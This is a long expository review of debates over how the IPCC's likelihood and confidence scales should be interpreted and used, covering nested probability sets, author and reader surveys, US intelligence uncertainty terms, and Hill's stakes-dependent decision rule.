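Harris is right that weight in Keynes's sense does not increase when someone makes a vaguer claim. But evidence can support a vague claim better than a precise one. A crude study, for example, might rule out a probability of 50 percent but be too imprecise to distinguish 5 percent from 15. In the IPCC's sixth report, the two ends of the "very likely" range for climate sensitivity have different confidence levels, although the authors had the same research for both. Harris could reply that different parts of the research bear on each end. Helgeson and colleagues make a similar point when they insist that evidence must be evidence for a particular statement.

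The amount of evidence still matters, because a larger body of research will usually justify a narrower probability range at the same confidence level. We can therefore compare more and less evidence for one claim, or stronger and weaker claims on the same evidence. Helgeson and colleagues use "confidence" for both comparisons, but Keynes's term really only suits the first.

### Climate sensitivity in the sixth report

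Harris also asks where the distributions would come from. In their 2017 paper, Bradley and colleagues shaped their invented curves to match estimates of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had collected in 2007. Harris infers that they expect authors to take published curves and sort them into tiers. A larger set would then contain more studies, so it might seem to have more evidence behind it.

She objects that a published curve often uses only one line of evidence, such as past climates or recent warming, and leaves out other things its own authors know. Ranking such curves by plausibility does not combine their evidence into a complete estimate. In the invented example, a study of the temperature record alone would put the probability of a sensitivity below 2 °C at 20 percent, and a study of ancient climates alone would put it at 25 percent. A set containing both gives a range of 20 to 25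 percent, which excludes the 8 percent obtained from all the evidence together.

The authors of the sixth report did try to put the pieces together. They had four main kinds of evidence:

- knowledge of the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming
- temperature measurements since the start of the instrumental record
- reconstructions of past climates
- "emergent constraints", which use a pattern across climate models to link something observable today to climate sensitivity

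The instrumental record is short, and nobody knows exactly how much aerosols have offset the warming. Past climates show how the planet responded to larger changes, but scientists have to reconstruct both the temperatures and their causes.

As Harris recounts, the authors reasoned that if two independent lines of evidence each make a value below 2 °C improbable, together they make it even more improbable. Where one line constrained the answer more tightly than the others, the authors tended to follow it. Their best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range half as wide as the fifth report's. They borrowed some Bayesian principles but did not do a formal Bayesian calculation.

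A reviewer of the comment suggested treating each curve as the opinion of an imperfect expert, and confidence as a judgement about which experts to trust. Harris answers that no expert who knew the rest of the evidence would hold the opinion implied by a study that uses a single line of evidence. This seems correct for such studies, but the philosopher Corey Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, notes that the fifth report's estimates of climate sensitivity relied on studies that had combined several sources of evidence. Two studies of this kind can each give a complete estimate and still disagree, and it is reasonable to keep both in a set.

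### Which objections the 2025 reply answers

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, attribute the criticism to two misunderstandings. The first is about trading precision for confidence, which they defend, blaming the opposition to it on "an overzealous Bayesianism inapt for the IPCC context". The second is about procedure: they deny that their proposal commits the IPCC to any particular way of producing confidence judgements. They add that the sixth report used a version of the procedure that Harris criticises.

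Their defence of the trade-off helps answer the objection that all the sets rest on the same evidence. A strict Bayesian who has combined everything has one probability for each event, so she has no range to widen. IPCC authors are seldom in that position, and they weren't in it even for climate sensitivity. If they can defend several probability ranges, they can sensibly ask how well the evidence supports each one. The objection is therefore stronger against the comparison with Keynes than against the trade-off.

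The second point largely answers the practical objection. In the 2018 paper, Helgeson and colleagues use the nested sets to define when findings are consistent, and do not ask anyone to sort curves. They expect that a check would typically need no more than two sets. Authors do not need a detailed distribution either. For example, one finding in the fifth report is that monsoon onset dates "are likely to be early or not to change much". A reader can model this with only two outcomes, a substantial delay and everything else, and give the second a probability of 66 to 100 percent.

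The same point limits the objection about fragments, which applies only if authors choose to build their sets from published curves. Bradley and colleagues are probably thinking of the sixth report's sea-level projections, which combine distributions from several methods in a probability box, a band drawn around their cumulative curves. These projections are good evidence that IPCC authors can carry out such a procedure, but whether the distributions inside the band are complete estimates depends on what went into each of them.

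Neither defence provides a principled ranking of the distributions or settles whether they are chances or beliefs. Leaving the procedure open makes the proposal easier to adopt, but two author teams then have less reason to expect that they rank distributions in the same way.

### Likelihoods as scores

Dethier doubts that the IPCC's likelihoods are either chances or beliefs, because they come from two incompatible kinds of statistics, classical and Bayesian. A classical 90 percent confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value nine times out of ten in the long run. A Bayesian 90 percent interval contains the true value with 90 percent probability, given a prior and the data. Interpreting one kind of interval as the other is a well-known mistake.

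The IPCC nevertheless combines Bayesian and classical results. For its sixth report, it assessed how much warming humans had caused by 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave 0.89 to 1.17 °C, a classical study 0.92 to 1.30 °C and a third study 0.94 to 1.22 °C. The IPCC took the smallest range in tenths of a degree that covers all three, 0.8 to 1.3 °C, and called it "likely", which here means neither a long-run frequency nor a Bayesian probability.

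The priors in Bayesian climate studies generally come from groups of outside experts or from mathematical rules meant to be neutral, so the resulting distributions do not show what the IPCC's authors would believe if they started from their own priors. This is less true of climate sensitivity in the sixth report, where the authors weighed the lines of evidence themselves.

Dethier proposes a "thin" reading, in which a likelihood is a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best method available, and confidence is a grade of how much the authors trust that method. On this reading, "likely (high confidence)" means that the method gives a score of at least 0.66 and that its remaining sources of error don't worry the authors much.

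On this account, if authors are fairly sure that fixing a flaw in a method would weaken the result, they should lower the likelihood. If they can't tell which way the result would move, they should lower the confidence. In the fifth report, for example, two studies implied that greenhouse gases very likely caused between 0.5 and 1.3 °C of warming from 1951 to 2010, but the authors lowered the likelihood to "likely" because the studies had left out some sources of uncertainty. Helgeson and colleagues could describe the same step as widening the probability range from 90–100 to 66–100 percent to keep confidence high. Dethier admits that author teams do not apply the distinction consistently.

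Dethier's reading fits what the IPCC does better than either of Harris's, but it makes the findings harder to use in expected utility calculations. These require probabilities, and a score for compatibility with the evidence may not be one. Dethier warns against putting the IPCC's likelihoods into a decision table "except with extreme care", but leaves open that they may sometimes be close enough. The IPCC could instead publish the probabilities it thinks the evidence warrants, though it would then be doing more than summarising the research. Dethier thinks the question of whether that is the IPCC's role has to be answered first.

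### Reporting the likelihood alone

Katharine Mach and colleagues analysed the uncertainty terms throughout the fifth report and found that author teams understood the relationship between likelihood and confidence in different ways, often without explaining how. In *Unleashing Expert Judgment in Assessment* (2017), they recommended a simpler framework in which the IPCC would emphasise numbers and, where it has a likelihood, preferably give only that. Harris describes this as eliminating the confidence scale.

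Helgeson and colleagues reject one argument for the change, that a likelihood already includes everything the authors know and so a confidence level adds nothing. If two policies depend on findings with the same likelihood, but one finding has much more research behind it, Helgeson and colleagues think it reasonable to give priority to the policy that depends on that finding. A reader who sees only likelihoods cannot do this. Dethier interprets a confidence level as the authors' opinion of the method that produced the likelihood, so on that interpretation the reader would lose that opinion instead.

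The case for leaving out confidence levels is stronger if readers misunderstand them anyway. Helgeson and colleagues accept that the IPCC might move confidence levels out of the main text and into the record of how authors reached each finding. Policymakers could then read a simpler summary, and analysts who needed the confidence levels could still look them up.

### Confidence as room for revision

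Intelligence agencies have the same problem with two scales. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate the probability that a judgement is true from analysts' confidence in it. They compare this to a criminal trial, where jurors should have solid evidence before they convict someone, even if guilt seems likely.

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. The first two resemble evidence and agreement, which the IPCC uses to set its confidence levels. The third is not part of the IPCC's scale, and it matters most when a decision can wait.

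The town that is considering a flood barrier can use it even with a single probability. At a best estimate of 16.5 percent, with a barrier at 2 million and a flood at 10 million, it does not build and its expected loss is 1.65 million. Now suppose that a survey would change the estimate to either 5 percent or 30 percent. For the average to stay at 16.5, the chance of the higher figure has to be 46 percent. The town would build only if the survey gave 30 percent, so its expected loss with the survey, in millions, is:

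$$0.54 \times 0.5 + 0.46 \times 2 = 1.19$$

The survey is therefore worth up to 0.46 million, if the risk of a flood in the meantime is negligible. If the town were sure that no survey could change the estimate, it should pay nothing for one. An ordinary Bayesian can use confidence in this way without sets of distributions or a new choice rule, but it does not help a town that has to decide today.

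*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reporting uncertainty in this way. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should give that number and add, for instance, that an hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of two. Replacing the number with "fairly unlikely" would throw away information. This method works for one forecaster with a best guess, but an IPCC team whose members cannot agree on a number would first have to settle on one. In the case of the divided coin experts, that number could be an average that none of them believes.

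## Whether authors and readers mean the same thing by a confidence level

Suppose the town in the flood example decides that a choice of this size requires high confidence. A university team and a government team review the same studies. The university team reports with high confidence that the probability of a flood is at most 15 percent. The government team uses "high" more sparingly. It would state the 15 percent limit with only medium confidence, and it reports a limit of 33 percent with high confidence. The barrier costs 2 million. Without it, the worst-case expected loss is 1.5 million using the university team's limit and 3.3 million using the government team's, so under maxmin expected utility the town builds the barrier only if it uses the government team's limit.

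The two teams agree about floods but use a confidence term differently, and the town can't tell this from their reports. Nested sets don't solve the problem, because their confidence levels are only ordinal. Each team can rank its own sets correctly, but nothing connects one team's "high" to the other's. A decision maker who uses both reports has to assume that the teams mean the same thing by the same words.

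### How IPCC teams arrive at the terms

Mach and colleagues counted the uncertainty terms in the fourth and fifth assessment reports. Authors used more terms in the fifth report and relied more on confidence levels, while low-certainty findings were rarer in its summaries. Whether a team gave a confidence level or only rated the evidence and agreement depended partly on the customs of its working group and discipline.

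The shift continued in the 2019 special reports. Confidence levels made up 94 percent of the uncertainty terms in the summary of the land report and 98.5 percent in the summary of the oceans and ice report, while likelihood terms made up about 5 percent and 1 percent. Most confidence levels therefore accompany statements with no likelihood term, which usually leaves a decision maker without a probability range to put into nested sets.

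Twelve authors who worked on those two reports, and two members of the IPCC's Bureau, which helps to train authors, explained in interviews how they understood the scales. Most thought that each combination of evidence and agreement has a correct confidence level, which authors can read off the chart in the 2010 guidance note, although the note leaves the choice to them. Two thought that a confidence level also means that the author personally stands behind the finding. An author who thinks this may well hesitate to write "high confidence" where a colleague who relies on the chart would not.

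They also differed about likelihood. Most saw a likelihood term as the output of a particular model or statistical analysis, so "very likely" might mean only that at least 90 percent of a model's runs gave the result. Omitting the confidence level implies high confidence, but an author who was just passing on a model's output may never have made that judgement. One author treated the confidence and likelihood scales as interchangeable and thought "very confident" and "very likely" expressed much the same degree of trust.

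Some of the inconsistency arises because authors do this work on top of their normal jobs, and because some teams added the uncertainty terms after writing the text, once they knew which findings would go into the summary. One author said a team had given its glacier projections only medium confidence because the models were relatively simple, but admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Only two of the fourteen people interviewed had worked on a physical science report, where likelihood terms are most common, so the interviews are a poor guide to the authors who use those terms most.

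The 2026 preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* makes a similar complaint that confidence statements often come from expert judgement instead of a transparent process that others could repeat. Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 guidance note, co-wrote it. It recommends starting from systematic reviews, which collect and appraise the studies on a question by a stated procedure, and suggests intermediate steps for topics without one. Two teams that follow the same procedure should agree on a confidence level more often. However, the recommendation covers only quantitative studies of how past policies worked.

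### What numbers IPCC authors attach to the terms

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts working on the sixth assessment report and its special reports. In 2018, 346 of them opened the online survey, though many skipped questions. Only 16 physical scientists answered, and 13 of them (81 percent) said they followed the guidance note always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers and social scientists.

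The experts saw seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement and chose a confidence level for each, with 210 to 247 people answering per combination. Their answers broadly followed the guidance note, with confidence rising as evidence and agreement improved. Evidence counted slightly more than agreement. But when both were low, only 12 percent followed the note and declined to give a confidence level.

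Kause and colleagues then asked each expert for the lower and upper ends of the probability range conveyed by "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high and with medium confidence. The experts did this once for the phrases alone and once for sentences from IPCC reports, such as one about a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a large system of ocean currents. An answer counted as accurate if the whole range lay inside the official one.

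| Phrase | Official range | Answers inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

Fewer than one in ten experts gave eight accurate ranges out of eight, and these are people who write the reports. Their ranges for "very unlikely" were 16 percentage points wide on average, which cannot fit inside an official range of 10. (The official ranges are easy to mix up. At one point, the paper itself gives 66–100 percent as the range for "very likely".)

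Part of the trouble may be that the scales suit some disciplines badly. One participant thought work in engineering and the social sciences is often about setting out different perspectives, and asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

When "medium confidence" replaced "high confidence", both ends of the experts' probability ranges moved towards 50 percent, and the ranges widened by about 3 percentage points. The experts apparently treated medium confidence as a reason to discount the likelihood term, contrary to the official definitions.

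Kause and colleagues contrast this result with the proposal by Bradley and colleagues, in which a wider range goes with higher confidence. The two do not really conflict, because the proposal compares ranges based on the same evidence. In the survey, the stated term stayed the same while the support for it varied, and weaker support is a natural reason to expect a wider range.

The result is still a problem for anyone applying the proposal to existing reports. Suppose a team writes "likely (medium confidence)" and means 55 to 85 percent, because it has already allowed for its doubts. A user who follows the official definitions will put 66 to 100 percent into the medium-confidence set. The user then has the wrong range, and may also discount the finding a second time because its confidence is only medium.

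### What readers infer from a likelihood term

David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in several countries to translate the IPCC's likelihood terms into numbers. Summarising this work, Kause and colleagues report that people's numbers tend to be closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC's, and that people interpret the terms in line with what they already believe. Printing the range beside the term, as in "likely (66–100%)", can reduce both problems.

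Readers may also take a likelihood term as a sign of how good the evidence is. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. The experiments compared the IPCC's term "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small possibility", which convey a similar probability but draw attention to the chance that the event will happen.

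In one experiment, 481 UK residents read either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Both groups translated their phrase into a probability of about 20 percent, well inside the official range for "unlikely". They then imagined a climate scientist using the phrase about a rise in temperature during a round-table discussion. Of those who read "unlikely", 48 percent thought the scientist was disagreeing with the others, compared with 22 percent of those who read "a small possibility". Another task used a graph showing how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise. When asked to name an "unlikely" amount, 60 percent of participants chose one that no model had produced, compared with 11 percent when the phrase was "a small possibility".

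A round table may lead people to imagine an argument, so Juanchich and colleagues tested the phrases in newspaper headlines with another 414 people. For a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, people who read "unlikely" thought far fewer scientists would agree and the evidence was weaker. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the effect on perceived agreement was small, and the difference in perceived evidence was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, the effects also depended on what people already believed about the climate.

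A reader of "unlikely (high confidence)" may therefore infer from "unlikely" that the evidence and agreement are poor, then learn from "high confidence" that they are good. The experiments tested likelihood terms without confidence levels, so they don't show which impression readers would keep.

The IPCC could avoid "unlikely" by saying that the opposite is likely, but other wordings worked better in an experiment with 802 people. Juanchich and colleagues showed participants forecasts attributed to the IPCC. Participants thought more scientists would agree with a forecast that gave warming "a small probability" of reaching 3 °C, or a probability of 10–33 percent, than with one that called this "unlikely" or said warming was likely not to reach 3 °C. Decision makers need numerical ranges anyway, and these seem to serve other readers at least as well as words do.

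### Likelihood and confidence in American intelligence reports

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the intelligence agencies of the United States. Its rules for reporting uncertainty are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is called, has seven likelihood terms, each with an approved synonym. Many of the words are the same as the IPCC's, but the numbers are different:

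| ODNI's term | ODNI's range | Closest IPCC term | IPCC's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

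ODNI's probability ranges meet at their edges, while the IPCC's overlap, which affects the trade-off between precision and confidence. If an IPCC team can defend only the claim that an event's probability is below a third, it can call the event "unlikely". An intelligence analyst with the same evidence has no single term for that range, because it spans three of ODNI's terms. Choosing one of them would mean claiming more precision than the evidence supports.

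The directive also lets analysts state a confidence level, but "to avoid confusion" it forbids them to put it in the same sentence as a likelihood term. The IPCC's finding that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest period, with "medium confidence", would break this rule. Analysts can still report both in separate sentences, as in a made-up example from the National Intelligence University (2024). The analysts write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, then add in a second sentence that they have moderate confidence in this judgement. A decision maker could use the likelihood and confidence together, as with an IPCC finding.

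The university's paper, from about 2019, describes how the agencies came to separate confidence from probability. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it soon dropped the experiment. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes contained confidence levels that nobody had defined. Two years later, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. Senior officials still found the confidence statements confusing. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts writing the most prominent reports to separate confidence statements from probabilities, and the 2015 directive extended the separation to all agencies.

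Separating the sentences did not settle what the confidence levels mean. The directive mentions some things confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but never defines "high confidence". According to the National Intelligence University, most agencies use the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but different criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also consider how many assumptions the analysts had to make, how hard the question is or whether someone might be deceiving the analysts. Most reports seem to state "moderate" confidence.

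The paper also calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and then express low confidence in that judgement. But the combination makes sense with nested sets. If the only evidence is an intercepted order that might be a forgery, the smallest set could contain only probabilities above 95 percent and the next could go down to 30 percent, so the best estimate is close to certainty but has little support. Analysts who find this nonsensical must mean something else by confidence, perhaps something that limits how extreme a probability can be.

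Analysts may not follow the official scale closely. In The Cipher Brief, someone who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", but by this account they seldom have the official percentages in mind.

### Hill's urn scale

Hill proposes a way to check whether two people mean the same thing by a confidence level. He starts from a familiar method for probabilities. If Ann and Bob both say that an event has a probability of 0.25, they can check that they mean the same thing by each comparing the event with drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 5 red balls and 15 blue ones. They agree if both consider the event and the draw equally probable. This works because any reasonable person who knows the contents of the urn, and nothing else relevant, will give red a probability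 of 0.25. Philosophers call this the Principal Principle, after a paper by David Lewis.

For confidence, Hill uses urns that each hold 20 balls, all either red or blue, in proportions nobody knows exactly. Someone has drawn a ball 2n times, putting it back each time, and exactly half of the draws were red. The claim is always that the probability of red on the next draw is at least 0.4. Only n, and therefore the amount of evidence, varies from one urn to another.

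A Bayesian calculation gives an idea of how the support grows. The claim is true if at least 8 of the 20 balls are red. Suppose that every number of red balls from 0 to 20 is equally probable before the first draw. Then the probability that the claim is true is:

| n | Draws seen | Red draws | Probability that at least 8 balls are red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 68% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 81% |
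| 20 | 40 | 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 99.6% |

Hill mentions this calculation as one possible measure of the weight of evidence, but his scale does not depend on it. Experts only have to say which of two claims they are more confident about, and never have to state such a probability.

The university team from the flood example would compare its confidence in its own claim, that the probability of a flood is at most 15 percent, with its confidence in the claim about the urn after two draws. If it is more confident of the flood claim, it would repeat the comparison with ten draws, then 40, until it is equally confident of both claims. The number of draws at that point, n, is the team's confidence on the scale. The government team would do the same. If both arrive at 40 draws, the town knows that one team's "high" and the other's "medium" are the same level. An assessment body could also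 define its terms this way, for example by reserving "high confidence" for claims that match 40 draws or more.

In terms of nested sets, each set C gets the smallest n for which every distribution in C agrees with the claim about the urn. With Eₙ for the event that the next ball from the urn is red:

$$\gamma(C) = \min\{\,n : p(E_n) \ge 0.4 \text{ for every } p \in C\,\}$$

A larger set contains more distributions that could violate the claim, so making the claim hold for all of them takes at least as many draws. The required number of draws, n, therefore never falls as confidence rises.

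Everyone shares the same scale only if people rank the urns in the same order. Hill assumes that rational people with no other information do. If all the available information gives one claim more weight of evidence than another, a rational person is more confident of the first claim. Hill calls this a weight-of-evidence version of the Principal Principle. He proves that it is enough to ensure that when Ann and Bob translate their confidence levels through the urns, a higher level for Ann corresponds to a higher level for Bob.

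The proof is only about order. Ann may be a nervous person who feels less sure after 40 draws than Bob does. They still have the same confidence on Hill's scale if each matches a claim to 40 draws, because the scale measures how much evidence of a standard kind would make a person equally sure. This is arguably more useful to the town than knowing how sure scientists feel, since the town is choosing how well supported a finding should be.

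Hill leaves open whether claims on different scales can always be ranked by how much evidence is behind them. A second scale could use urns with more balls or a limit other than 0.4. The Bayesian measure in the table can rank any two claims, but other accounts of weight may leave some pairs unranked. In that case, Hill suggests using only scales that are comparable with each other. An assessment body could avoid the problem by using a single scale throughout.

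It is harder to see how experts would compare an urn with a body of research. Draws from an urn are all equally reliable, so only their number matters. Climate studies also differ in quality, and they may share the same mistaken assumption. An urn also has no equivalent of agreement, which is half of the IPCC's basis for confidence. A scientist whose field is split between two well-supported models might be unable to say whether that situation is better or worse than having 40 draws from an urn.

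Hill's 2019 paper mentions a web tool that elicits people's confidence on this scale, but it reports no trial with experts. A trial could check whether scientists can make the comparison, and whether the same scientist would name roughly the same number of draws a month later with no new evidence.

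## Choosing with nested sets when the stakes decide how much confidence is needed

Even if the town and its scientists agree on what "high confidence" means, the town still has to decide whether building a flood barrier requires high confidence or only medium. Hill's maxim is that the higher the stakes in a decision, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it may play a role.

His example is a regional governor who has to decide whether to permit a factory whose fumes will damage nearby maize if the wind carries them to the fields. The meteorologists disagree somewhat, but the governor thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their opinions well, so he grants permission. The project then falls through, and he receives a proposal to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The danger now is that its pollen will reach ordinary maize, which the experts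 consider exactly as probable as the fumes reaching the fields, because both depend on the same weather. The governor judges both the benefits and the possible harm to be a thousand times greater. The same estimate and arithmetic would lead him to approve the maize too, but he isn't confident enough in the estimate to rely on it when the stakes are this high.

On Hill's account, the governor holds the same beliefs about the wind, with the same confidence, in both decisions. Only the confidence he demands changes. This answers the Bayesian objection that beliefs about the wind should not depend on what someone plants. Similarly, an investor might put money into a company that makes a controversial new vaccine but refuse to let his daughter take it.

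Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends the maxim as a case of the more general principle that tools should suit the task. A medium-sized hammer is enough to break up a bookcase, but demolishing a building takes a wrecking ball. Similarly, demanding solid evidence for a trivial decision would be pedantic, and relying on a hunch would be irresponsible when many lives are at stake and there is an alternative.

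### From the stakes to a choice

To apply the maxim, the decision maker values each option in three steps. She finds the option's stakes, which in Hill's main model means the worst outcome it could have. She then looks up which of her nested sets goes with stakes of that size. Finally, she works out the option's lowest expected utility over that set, as in ordinary maxmin expected utility. In symbols, with u for utility:

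$$\sigma(f) = -u(\text{worst outcome of } f), \qquad V(f) = \min_{p \in D(\sigma(f))} EU_p(f)$$

The minus sign makes the stakes σ(f) larger as the worst outcome gets worse. D is what Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient. Despite the name, it is a function and not a single number: it takes a level of stakes and returns one of the nested sets. Higher stakes must never return a smaller set:

$$r \le s \;\Rightarrow\; D(r) \subseteq D(s)$$

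Within that limit, the decision maker can choose how quickly the sets grow. If she uses the same set at all stakes, her rule is ordinary maxmin.

Suppose the town's scientists put the probability of a flood at 0 to 15 percent with medium confidence and at 0 to 33 percent with high confidence. The town accepts medium confidence for options that could lose it up to 1 million and requires high confidence for anything larger. Without the barrier it could lose 10 million, so it uses the larger set, 0 to 33 percent, and values going without at −3.3 million, the expected loss at 33 percent. The barrier costs 2 million, so the town builds it.

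The town also owns a sports pavilion by the same river. A flood would do 100,000 of damage to it, and a small barrier would cost 20,000. Both amounts are a hundredth of the earlier ones, so using a single set for both decisions would give the same answer. But medium confidence is enough at these lower stakes. The worst expected loss is then 15,000, less than the cost of the barrier, so the town leaves the pavilion unprotected.

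Under a policy with only two sets, the upper bound on expected loss jumps from 150,000 to about 330,000 when the possible loss rises just above 1 million. Hill's formal model avoids this by requiring the sets to grow without jumps.

The engineer with data on reactor failures could choose among her confidence intervals in the same way. Hill suggests she might use the 99.9 percent interval for a nuclear installation. If she considers the same technology for a smelting plant, where a failure would do less harm, the 95 percent interval from the same data might be enough.

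Hill is more committed to the general approach than to the measure of stakes or the use of maxmin, and both can be replaced. Stakes could instead depend on an option's best outcome, on the gap between its best and worst outcomes, or on the worst outcome of any option on offer. Once the stakes have determined the set, the decision maker could use a mixture of the lowest and highest expected utility instead of using maxmin. Some combinations make little sense. For example, it is hard to see why someone who measures stakes by the best outcome would be pessimistic enough to use maxmin.

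### The governor's two bets

Hill turns the governor's two decisions into bets on an urn with a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows for certain that between 1 and 10,000 of the balls are red. His advisers, experts on urns who have not been able to count the balls in this one, estimate that at most 10 are red.

Bet g, which stands for the factory, pays $10,000 if the next ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. Bet f, which stands for the modified maize, is the same bet multiplied by 1,000, so it pays $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. To keep the arithmetic simple, let utility be money. For both bets the lowest expected value comes from the highest probability of red. On the advisers' limit, that probability is 10 in a million, or 0.00001, and g is worth:

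$$0.99999 \times 10{,}000 - 0.00001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 9{,}989.90$$

On the limit that is certain, the probability of red can be as high as 0.01. For f, in millions:

$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -0.1$$

So f is worth minus $100,000. If the governor trusts his advisers when he could lose $1 million but not when he could lose $1 billion, he uses these two values, and so he takes g and refuses f.

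| | At most 10 red (advisers) | At most 10,000 red (certain) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet g | $9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Bet f | $9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

The governor's choices come from the top left and bottom right of the table. Anyone who uses one set of probabilities for both bets has to stay in one column, where the bets are either both worth taking or both worth refusing. The same is true for limits other than the two in the table. Both bets break even when the probability of red is 1 in 101, so both are worth taking if the limit is below that and neither is if the limit is above it.

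Hill suggests reading the payoffs as units of utility instead of dollars, to rule out risk aversion as the explanation. Losing $1 billion may be more than a thousand times as bad as losing $1 million, so if the payoffs were in dollars, even a Bayesian with one probability could take g and refuse f. Utilities already include how the governor feels about large losses, so a Bayesian has to treat the two bets alike.

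### An axiom that works in one direction

The governor's choices violate an axiom of ordinary maxmin that Gilboa and Schmeidler call C-independence. If utility is money, the axiom requires a person's preference between two options to stay the same when every outcome of both is multiplied by the same positive number, or when the same amount is added to every outcome. Refusing f while accepting g violates this requirement because f is g multiplied by 1,000.

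Hill replaces C-independence with a weaker axiom, S-independence, where the S stands for "stakes-corrected". Under this axiom, lowering the stakes may make an uncertain option look better compared with a sure amount, but never worse. Suppose someone would rather risk losing $1,000 if some event happens than pay $250 for certain. Under both axioms, she must also prefer risking $50 to paying $12.50, which is the same choice at a twentieth of the size. If she would rather pay the $250, she must also pay the $12.50 under C-independence, but under S-independence she may risk the $50 instead.

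The rule behaves this way because the set shrinks or stays the same as the stakes fall, and the lowest expected utility over a smaller set can't be lower than over a larger set that contains it.

Hill proves that a person's choices fit the rule exactly when they satisfy S-independence and a few other axioms. Two of those other axioms, on dominance and on hedging, also need stakes-corrected versions. If C-independence replaces S-independence, the rule reduces to ordinary maxmin, so whether someone should prefer Hill's rule to maxmin depends largely on whether she thinks a rational person may price a bet differently when its size changes.

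Bayesians often defend their theory by appealing to Dutch books, collections of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Hill shows that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person who prices bets with nested sets, even though her prices vary with the stakes. Because the sets are nested, at least one distribution belongs to all of them. Every bet she accepts has an expected gain of zero or more under all the distributions in its own set, including this shared one. Expected gains add up, so the whole collection also has an expected gain of zero or more under the shared distribution, and it therefore can't be certain to lose money. This removes one common reason for calling her prices irrational, though it doesn't prove that they are reasonable.

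### Why an order of confidence is enough

The town's policy for its two barriers needed only the order of the two confidence levels, because it used "high" and "medium" just as names for a larger and a smaller set.

Suppose the town instead uses weights. It considers only two probabilities of a flood, 15 and 33 percent, and finds 15 percent more plausible. If it gives them weights of 60 and 40 percent, the average probability is 22.2 percent, the expected loss is 2.22 million, and a barrier for 2 million is worth building. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, the average is 18.6 percent, the expected loss is 1.86 million, and the barrier isn't worth building. The order of plausibility is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to decide whether to build.

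Other rules that use confidence also need numbers. The smooth ambiguity rule of Peter Klibanoff and colleagues (2005) passes each distribution's expected utility through a curve φ that makes bad results count for more, then averages the results using a weight for each distribution. The variational rule of Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues (2006) adds a penalty c(p), which is larger for less plausible distributions, to each distribution's expected utility and takes the lowest total.

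| Rule | Value of option f | What it needs to know about the distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | $\sum_p \mu(p)\,EU_p(f)$ | A numerical weight μ(p) for each |
| Smooth ambiguity | $\sum_p \mu(p)\,\phi(EU_p(f))$ | A numerical weight μ(p) for each |
| Variational | $\min_p\,[EU_p(f) + c(p)]$ | A numerical penalty c(p) for each |
| Stakes and nested sets | $\min_{p \in D(\sigma(f))} EU_p(f)$ | Their order |

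This contrast does not hold for an older rule. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, score each distribution for reliability, discard those below a threshold and apply maxmin to the rest. Although the scores are numerical, the rule needs only an order and a place to cut it, as nested sets do. Suppose three distributions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The first two survive, and they still survive if the scores change to 100, 7 and 1 and the threshold to 5. Hill has named the ordinal form of his own sets as a crucial difference from similar earlier models, but he concedes in a footnote that Gärdenfors and Sahlin themselves noted that they required only the order. The more important difference is that they have no formal account of how the threshold should change with the decision, which the cautiousness coefficient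 provides.

Under Hill's rule, somebody still has to make a hard judgement about which set goes with which stakes. In the example with two flood probabilities, the town would build if it used both and would not build if it used only the 15 percent. The town makes that decision itself under Hill's rule, whereas with weights the experts make part of it through the numbers they supply.

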